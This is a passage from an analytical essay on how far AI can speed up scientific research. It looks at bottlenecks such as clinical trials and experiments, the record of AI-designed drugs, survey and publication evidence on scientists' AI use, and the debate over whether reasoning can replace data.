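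Equipment can also be scarce. Astronomers compete for nights on large telescopes, and biologists wait for shared instruments. Money can buy more equipment, though a new telescope or chip plant takes years to build. Materials and energy cost more as tests get bigger. A few milligrams of a compound are enough for cells in a dish, but a large trial may need kilograms that are pure enough to give to people.

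Studies of people need volunteers with the right condition, and finding them can take years. Researchers also need permission from ethics committees, safety officers and the owners of data. Funding is slow too, and Blekhman estimates that researchers who get a grant wait 12 to 18 months for it.

### Clinical trials

Drug development runs into all of these limits. A developer usually tests a new drug in three phases before asking a regulator to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the typical figures published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

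| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the percentages suggests that about 6% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) gives a slightly higher success rate of roughly 10%. It also puts the whole process, including laboratory work, at ten to fifteen years.

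The cost of developing a drug is disputed. A widely cited estimate from Tufts University is about $2.6 billion per approved drug. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects that figure and says non-profit developers have produced drugs for no more than $186 million, including the cost of failures.

Adding participants can shorten some trials. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 200 heart attacks, and 2% of the participants have one each year. With 2,000 participants the trial takes five years, and with 10,000 it takes one. But adding participants doesn't help much when it takes years to see whether a treatment has slowed each person's disease. Shaywitz (2026) writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

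*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review co-written by Shaywitz, compared equal improvements at different points in drug development and found that raising the success rate in trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. The FDA's figures help explain why. With the other rates unchanged, the share of drugs getting through all three phases would rise from about 6% to 9% if every drug passed Phase 1, but to about 19% if every drug passed Phase 2. Better choices by the end of Phase 2 also keep hopeless drugs out of Phase 3, where a failure costs far more.

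### Eroom's law

Even though drug companies' tools improved greatly over several decades, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Research spending per new drug therefore rose nearly a hundredfold. This trend is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because it runs opposite to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

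Over part of the period in which drug research became less productive, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automated screening cut the cost of testing them tenfold. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) ask how productivity could fall despite these gains.

They answer that the tests may have become worse at predicting what happens in patients. They call a test's ability to predict this its predictive validity, and measure it as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their performance where it matters, such as in a clinical trial.

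The accuracy of a screening test matters a great deal when good candidates are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 candidates would work in patients. A laboratory test catches 90% of those, which is 9, and wrongly passes 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 hits are real. If following up each hit costs $100,000, the developer spends about $5.7 million for every working drug it finds.

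| | Real hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real | Follow-up cost per working drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 10,000 candidates | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | $5.7 million |
| Half the false positives, 10,000 candidates | 9 | 250 | 3.5% | $2.9 million |
| Original test, 20,000 candidates | 18 | 999 | 1.8% | $5.7 million |

Doubling the candidates finds twice as many working drugs, but the follow-up bill doubles too. Halving the false positives finds the same number of drugs for about half the money. Scannell and Bosley express the relationship in terms of odds:

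Odds that a hit is real = starting odds × (share of working candidates that pass ÷ share of failures that pass)

In the example, the starting odds are 10 to 9,990, and the test multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Doubling the number of candidates changes neither the starting odds nor the multiplier.

A developer with more candidates could also set a stricter pass mark, but this helps little if the scores are a poor guide to quality, as with the imperfect judge of inventions. Across much of the range that Scannell and Bosley modelled, raising the correlation between scores and quality by 0.1 improved the hits more than screening ten times as many candidates. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, found one for every 70, and more of the candidates they passed were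 bad.

The arithmetic is sound, and other assumptions about how quality is distributed mostly gave similar results. The historical explanation is less certain. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests get used less once they have led to effective treatments. For example, a compound that kills bacteria in a dish often kills them in a patient, so researchers found effective antibiotics and moved on to diseases with worse tests. This is plausible but hard to check, because developers seldom measure how well their early tests predict the final outcome.

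There is good reason to doubt many current animal tests. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised trials in people. It reports no evidence that animal results for stroke carry over to people, despite heavy investment.

AI that proposes more molecules for the same tests adds candidates without improving each one's odds of success. AI could improve those odds by predicting results in humans better than animal tests do, but it would need data linking early measurements to what later happened to patients.

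### How AI-designed drugs have done

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting drugs have got past Phase 2.

AI-discovered drugs have so far done better on safety than on effectiveness. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of molecules from companies built around AI passed Phase 1, well above the industry's past average. About 40% passed Phase 2, roughly the usual rate, though the sample was small. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, so AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Their effectiveness depends more on whether the developer chose the right target,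 usually a protein the drug should block or activate.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best test so far of using AI both to choose a drug target and to design a molecule for it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK as the target, and another program generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the industry standard at three to five years.

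Insilico then tested the drug in healthy volunteers and in 71 patients, who received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough for a noticeable benefit. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average a lot.

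A Phase 3 trial should settle whether Insilico's drug works. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the plan is to treat 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each. AI may have saved Insilico two or three years at the start of the drug's development, but the last patient to join will still need a year of treatment.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. In a Phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking Sotyktu, an approved rival, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA expects to decide in March 2027.

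Zasocitinib's inventors started around 2016 and relied heavily on physics-based simulation, with some machine learning. Calling it the first AI-designed drug would therefore overstate AI's role, though many headlines will probably do so if regulators approve the drug. It also targets the same protein as Sotyktu, whose approval in 2022 had shown that blocking that protein works. The trial is strong evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but it provides little evidence on whether AI can find new targets.

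Other results are mixed. PharmaVoice reports that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI to treat the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond Phase 1. Recursion, another AI company, cut back its pipeline after disappointing trials. But its drug REC-4881 reduced the number or size of bowel polyps by a median of 43% in patients with an inherited condition that has no approved drug. The pharmaceutical company Takeda had already made the molecule, and Recursion used AI to find the new use.

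The computer scientist Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, thinks AI has become good at designing drug molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets. Shaywitz reports a supporting figure from her: about a quarter of the drug projects under way in 2024, counted by target, were aimed at 37 targets. Many companies pursue these targets because someone has already shown that they matter.

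It is too early to conclude that AI can't raise success rates in clinical trials. Slow feedback from trials holds back drug developers and also makes it hard to judge their tools. The drugs now in Phase 3 were designed with software that is several years old, and large trials of drugs designed with 2026 models won't produce results until around 2030 at the earliest.

### Learning during scale-up

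Outside medicine, a product that works well in the laboratory may still be years from the market, because engineers learn some things only by making it in quantity. A computer chip plant, for example, builds hundreds of chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, which may take two or three months to go through hundreds of steps. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any step can ruin a chip.

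If fatal defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has none with probability e^(−DA). Suppose a new process starts with one defect per square centimetre and each chip covers one square centimetre, so 37% of the chips work. Engineers trace the defects, change the process and run new wafers. If each round takes three months and halves the defects, the share of working chips rises to 61%, then 78%, then 88% after nine months.

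AI could spot patterns in defects that engineers miss. It might then cut defects to a quarter in each round instead of half, which would get the plant to 78% in three months instead of six. But the wafers would still have to go through the plant. Engineers save some of that time by running many variations at once and testing short sequences of steps separately.

Finding rare faults requires making even more units. If one battery cell in a million has a flaw that makes it catch fire, a manufacturer would have to test about three million cells to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fire. No pilot plant makes that many, so some of the testing happens after customers have bought the product.

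### Shortening the delays

The biggest savings in medicine would probably come from better surrogate measures, which are early signs that stand in for a later outcome, as cholesterol levels do for heart attacks. A good surrogate could shorten a five-year trial to one year, but a bad one can lead doctors to use harmful treatments. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats and were confident this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

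AI can search scans, blood tests and genetic data for promising surrogates. Researchers still have to follow patients long enough to confirm that the early sign predicts the outcome, and that changing the sign with a drug also changes the outcome. Companies have limited reason to pay for this work, because a proven surrogate also helps their rivals. Shaywitz suggests that disease charities and public funders may have to pay for it.

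Developers can also save time by starting one stage before the previous one ends. Companies working on Covid-19 vaccines overlapped their trial phases and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the first vaccines were in use within a year of the virus being sequenced. This approach is expensive when a product fails, as most drugs do. AI could reduce the money wasted by helping developers predict which products are likely to succeed before they start the next stage early.

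Software should also help with recruitment, by finding suitable patients in medical records and choosing hospitals that are likely to enrol them. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to handle statistics and paperwork but not the "nitty gritty" of negotiating with hundreds of trial sites and signing up patients. He may be underrating AI agents, which can already do a lot of office work. But agents can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease, and patients still have to agree to join.

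Simulation can replace some physical tests where scientists know the equations well, as they do for parts of chip manufacturing. Nobody has equations that reliably predict how a new drug will affect a whole person, so a simulated trial would predict effects in people as poorly as the tests used to build it. AI can schedule scarce instruments such as telescopes better or get more information out of each measurement, but people still have to build new ones.

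Some delays would shrink if institutions worked differently. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It managed this largely by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Universities could speed up approvals in similar ways, and AI could draft applications and check them for mistakes.

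Faster decisions by drug regulators would save relatively little time. The FDA's priority review of zasocitinib should take about six months, at the end of a project that began around 2016. Regulators could save much more time by accepting smaller or shorter trials. But without good surrogate endpoints, that would let more useless or harmful drugs reach patients, and people would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

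## What AI has done so far to the output of research

If AI speeds up the early stages of research while experiments and trials take as long as before, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this has begun. The study, a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group, draws on about 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

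### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day, and about three-quarters said it saved them time. The widely quoted average saving of just under seven hours a week covers only those who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the others save nothing, the average for all the scientists is about five hours. Someone who saves five hours in a 45-hour week could do about 13% more, assuming the freed hours are as productive as the rest.

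Scientists put most of the time they save with AI back into research. According to *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, they spend nearly 30% of the saved time on more of the same kind of work, about 20% on experiments and data collection, and another 20% or so on harder problems.

Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone with the average saving, a quarter is about 1.7 hours a week. In an interview with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu calls this the "verification tax". The tax was highest in the health and life sciences, where checking a prediction may require a laboratory experiment.

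### The growing queue

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When asked what held them back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, more than named any other stage. In the physical sciences and engineering, 30% did.

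DeepTech illustrates the problem with the example of a laboratory that comes up with ten promising candidates a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of candidates to 100 while testing capacity rises to ten, the laboratory runs only a quarter more tests and leaves 90 candidates untested each month.

A longer queue of hypotheses is useful if the laboratory can pick out the best ones, but models have so far been poor at that. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. The 41% figure therefore doesn't show how many of them are good.

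AI also seems to influence which questions scientists choose. More than 60% of respondents said it had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to study risky, unfamiliar topics. These answers are compatible if AI makes it easier to learn about other fields but offers the quickest rewards where data are plentiful and results are easy to check.

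### How far to trust the survey

The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. They also estimated for themselves how much time they saved, which people can badly misjudge. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to measure time savings as well as ask people about them.

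Google also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI tools to scientists. Codreanu and colleagues describe the study as a Google and Google DeepMind research effort, and 15 of the 18 authors, including all three leaders, work for one or the other. This gives more reason to doubt the reported time savings than the reported backlog, which does little to promote Google's tools. But the backlog could have grown for reasons other than AI, such as a shortage of money for experiments, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists who didn't use AI.

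### What scientists use AI for

Records of what people type into chatbots don't rely on anyone's memory. In the Gemini conversations that appeared to involve real research, about 42% of use was for quantitative analysis and modelling. Scientists used specialised models for different work, such as predicting protein structures, so these models and chatbots mostly complemented each other.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table compares the share of sessions spent on three tasks with Anthropic's estimate of how researchers divide their working time, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

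| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users, who ranked forming ideas as the activity most important to their results, followed by data gathering. AI use is therefore lowest, relative to the time spent, on the tasks scientists consider most important. Data gathering often involves physical work, which a chatbot can't do. The figure for ideas may be too low, because people can get ideas during a session that Anthropic classified as data analysis.

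*Science at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose directions for research, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. In a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is unsurprising because they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

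Anthropic also estimated how much output could rise. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science, which need little physical work, would roughly double with current AI capabilities and grow as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI did every non-physical step. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. Because they describe what AI might make possible, they don't conflict with the much smaller gain implied by the hours scientists say they save.

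### Papers, citations and topics

Publication records cover many more scientists than any survey. The largest study of these records is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The model identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI.

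Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

These are differences between groups of scientists, so AI didn't necessarily cause all of them. Productive, well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools. AI users would also look more productive even if AI did nothing for productivity, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to use it. If 1% of all papers used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having written at least one AI paper, compared with 10% for a scientist with ten. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they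 compared scientists with similar early careers. That makes some real effect more likely, but it doesn't show that AI can triple anyone's output.

Hao and colleagues measured the narrowing of topics with software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. AI papers covered 4.63% less of the space than equally large samples of non-AI papers, and there was some narrowing in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a measure of how much science as a whole has narrowed. A narrowing that large across all of science would be surprising, because fewer than one paper in 100 used AI. The result is more useful as a warning about what could happen if most research came to resemble the AI papers.

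Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who followed up AI papers engaged with one another 22% less. One interpretation is that AI papers tend to complete work on established problems instead of prompting discussion of new ones.

Most of these papers used older kinds of AI. For chatbots, the best evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025), which looked for signs of machine-written text in preprints, the drafts that scientists post before peer review. After scientists began using language models to write, their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. The study followed the same people over time, which is more convincing than comparing users with non-users, though some may have adopted a chatbot just when they had more results to write up.

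Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing, which used to be a sign of a better paper, became a sign of a worse one among papers written with language models. Reviewers have therefore lost a useful clue just as they have more to read. But scientists who used the models cited a wider range of earlier work, so the narrowing found with older AI may not apply to chatbots.

### More papers without more progress

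Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most attempts to measure scientific progress find that it has stayed level or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They argue that if the number of papers doesn't limit progress, using AI to produce more won't help and could make things worse. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison of this approach to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth".

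AI could hinder research by using up readers' attention. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of them important, and a scientist has time to read 200 chosen at random. She will read about ten important ones. If AI doubles the number of papers to 2,000 but raises the number of important ones only to 60, she will read about six, even though the field has produced more of them.

AI can also produce errors that look like results. One cause is "leakage", in which a machine-learning model gets information during training that it shouldn't have when it is tested, like a student who sees the exam paper in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, often making the models look much better than they were.

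A more speculative worry is that AI could help a field hold on to a bad theory. Ancient astronomers who thought the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions reasonably accurate by adding more circles to the model. A neural network could likewise make excellent predictions and leave scientists less reason to look for a better explanation.

Even if research output is growing faster than progress, the extra output may still be useful. If ideas get harder to find, as economists' long-run figures suggest, the world needs more and more research to keep progress at the same pace, and progress might have been much slower without the extra research.

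Researchers also dispute the evidence of a slowdown. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) found that papers had become less "disruptive", meaning that later work citing a paper was more likely to cite that paper's references too. Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the decline to papers that appear in the database without references. These papers automatically get the highest possible disruptiveness score and are more common among older papers. Park's team has replied that a decline remains after accounting for these papers.

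AI might also help with the shortage of attention. If a search tool doubled the share of important papers in the scientist's reading, she would find 12 a year, more than the ten she started with. Reading is already one of the two main uses of ChatGPT among the scientists Liao and colleagues studied. Peer review could be harder to fix. Google DeepMind lists sustaining it among the problems policymakers must solve as AI agents take on more research.

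The paradox is a strong reason not to measure progress by the number of papers. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to slow science down, because AI does more than write papers. AlphaFold's predictions are useful even to biologists who haven't read the paper about it, and a proof that settles an old conjecture is progress regardless of how many other papers are published.

### Evidence from companies

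Counting the materials or products that come out of a company's research should be more informative than counting papers. In November 2024 a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, appeared to do this. It reported that an AI tool had helped 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers quoted its figures widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the website where he had posted it. The figures are too unreliable to use even as a rough guide, but the paper's withdrawal isn't evidence that AI doesn't help research.

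The remaining evidence from companies is more modest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 Procter & Gamble employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on real product-development problems for a day. Experts then rated their proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it.

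Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI can improve proposals. But nobody had to make or sell the products, and language models' research ideas have lost their advantage when people carried them out. Clinical trial results for AI-discovered drugs cover later stages, but they compare AI companies with the industry's past average rather than comparing randomly chosen projects.

### Better measures of discovery

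A good measure of research output would count only validated results and include the time and money spent on failures. One option is to record the time from question to validated answer, but the questions have to stay comparable. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects take one year and half take five, for an average of three years. If AI leads the laboratory to make 80% of its projects the short kind, the average falls to 1.8 years even though no project has become faster.

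How much AI speeds up research also depends on which stage counts as the finish. Insilico reached a candidate drug unusually quickly, but the Phase 3 trial still has to show that the drug works. In mathematics, where validation can take minutes, research clearly accelerated in 2026.

The cost per approved drug, including spending on failures, has not started to fall. Deloitte, a consulting firm that tracks large drug companies, put the average cost of developing a drug at $2.23 billion in 2024, up from $2.12 billion in 2023. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. These numbers rule out a large effect of AI on approvals so far. They are of very little use for predicting what current models will do, because they vary a lot from year to year and most of the drugs entered development long before today's AI existed.

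Economists prefer a broader measure called research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the amount of research effort. Effort has to include computing as well as people. For example, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million might produce 10 validated results a year. If it spends another $3 million on AI and produces 12 with the same number of scientists, it gets 20% more results per scientist but about 8% fewer per dollar.

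Economists usually measure progress across a whole economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of labour and capital combined. This measure can't yet show whether AI has improved research, because new technology takes years to spread and TFP also rises when companies use AI for routine work.

Laboratories could find out much sooner by testing a random sample of the ideas in their backlogs and comparing the success rate with that of ideas from before they used AI. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month, two of them right, and now has 100, 20 of them right, then AI has added 18 correct ideas a month that are waiting for laboratory time. If only two of the 100 are right, AI has only increased the number of ideas the laboratory must test to find them.

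## Whether more intelligence can replace experiments

A laboratory with a long queue of untested ideas can add robots and staff or wait, but it would need fewer tests if someone could rule out most of the ideas by reasoning. DeepMind's founders had a much broader ambition, and their early motto was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Critics reply that science mostly lacks facts, which nobody can get by thinking. The dispute matters because the price of AI reasoning is falling quickly, while experiments still depend on processes that have not sped up, such as cell division.

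### Getting more out of less data

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes the boldest case for reasoning over experiments in *That Alien Message*. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The signal stops after about seven weeks, when it has delivered 4,194,304 bits (ones and zeros). These bits form one frame of a video of another universe, and a new frame arrives every ten years. Physicists work out much of that universe's physics from the first three frames, and the later ones add little.

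Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, waste nearly all the data they collect. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

The argument relies on a limit from information theory. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. An observer could still learn a lot from little data within this limit, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities they could tell apart. Twenty bits are enough to pick one out of about a million. The equations of general relativity fit on a few lines, while a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

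But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a bit of data is useful only if it depends on what one is trying to learn. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that most of the bits in footage of the apple don't. A few frames show that the apple speeds up at a steady rate, and further frames show the same thing.

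Even Newton's simpler theory would be hard to work out from the video. Under that theory, all masses attract one another, yet two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a weak attraction in the 1790s.

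An observer who knew only the video would have simpler explanations, such as a ground that pulls on everything or a camera in an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. Anyone who confidently deduced either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, perhaps not the leading one. A vast search might well include it. But laboratories with a backlog of untested hypotheses need observations that rule out the wrong ones.

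### Einstein's evidence and the 1911 test

Einstein himself is a better example of reasoning from little data. He developed general relativity with almost no new measurements, as Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Einstein's Speed*. Einstein started from a principle about what someone in a closed room can detect about its motion, then looked for the simplest law of gravity that fitted this principle and the rest of known physics. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein had learned from the other laws what a law of physics tends to look like, which left far fewer candidates. Other physicists might have spent decades adding corrections to Newton's theory as new measurements came in, then concluded that nobody could have found the answer sooner.

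A reader's comment on the essay corrected the history, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Einstein pursued a wrong theory from 1913 to 1915, and he abandoned it partly because its equations explained only half of a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He also relied on centuries of older data, which had shown that Newton's law was nearly right and that light and heavy objects fall at the same rate. So the example shows that a brilliant reasoner can skip some experiments when earlier ones have provided enough evidence. Yudkowsky also warns that the historical record is biased towards people who reached the truth first on the least evidence, and he advises readers to use all the evidence they can get.

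In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs it, proposed a way to test machines on the same problem. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory, and see whether it could derive general relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on reporting by *Nature*, describes several related attempts:

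- Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly failed.
- Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930. It could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because misdated documents had slipped into the training data.
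- Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong.

Hla's result is weak evidence about the best current systems. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, his model had 3.3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and was trained on about 22 billion word fragments, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A model restricted to old text may also fail because it had too little training text to become good at reasoning. The planetary experiment did not have that restriction. Its result is more worrying because the model failed to find the answer even though the data contained it.

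In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that such failures have a structural cause. He thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but has no mechanism for coming up with them. The data were too scarce for a model to find those assumptions as a statistical pattern, and nothing more basic implied them. He suggests that models need a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

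He may be right about the difficulty, but "structurally incapable" is a strong claim about systems that have since settled famous mathematical problems. Mullainathan called the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture real conceptual progress because the model introduced small new abstractions. Still, the model combined ideas from the existing literature to answer a question someone else had posed.

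Simulated worlds with invented laws would make a cleaner test than the 1911 one, because no leaked document could contain the answer. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes its project in which AI systems do experiments in worlds with different physics. Passing the 1911 test would show that a machine could propose a great theory from existing evidence. Physicists would still need to check the theory, as they checked general relativity by photographing stars during an eclipse.

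### Thinkism and the reply to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". *Thinkism* (2008) responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and within days has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

Kelly objects that the existing literature doesn't contain the facts needed for such feats. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by studying past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

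AlphaFold has since tested part of the scenario. It can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but self-assembling nanotechnology did not quickly follow. AlphaFold learned from past experiments, but it also made many new ones unnecessary, which readers of Kelly's argument might not have expected.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into how much a reasoner can conclude from given data and how much experiments can be sped up. On the first question, it lists inventions that people could have made long before they did. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to see cells. These examples suggest that other useful combinations remain to be found, although they are much easier to recognise in hindsight.

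Another example in the reply is a portrait of Napoleon made of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits, which half the people in one study recognised. They recognised him because they already knew his face. They could have learned almost nothing about a stranger from the same 168 bits. A reasoner can manage with little new data only if it already knows a lot about the subject.

According to the reply, an AI could make experiments faster and smaller, run many at once, and choose them better. One machine it describes tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A more intelligent system might also need only ten experiments to learn what a less intelligent one would learn from a thousand.

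The reply is less convincing when it suggests that a mind running ten million times as fast as a person's could overcome calendar time. Such a mind would finish its analysis sooner, then wait the equivalent of ten million years for a one-year experiment. The examples from the Second World War are also weaker evidence than they seem, because radar and the jet engine existed before the war, and governments sped up their development mostly with money and people.

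### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Ten experiments can sometimes replace a thousand. Suppose some combination of ten genes causes a disease. Each gene is either involved or not, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible mechanisms. Only one is correct, and each test takes three months.

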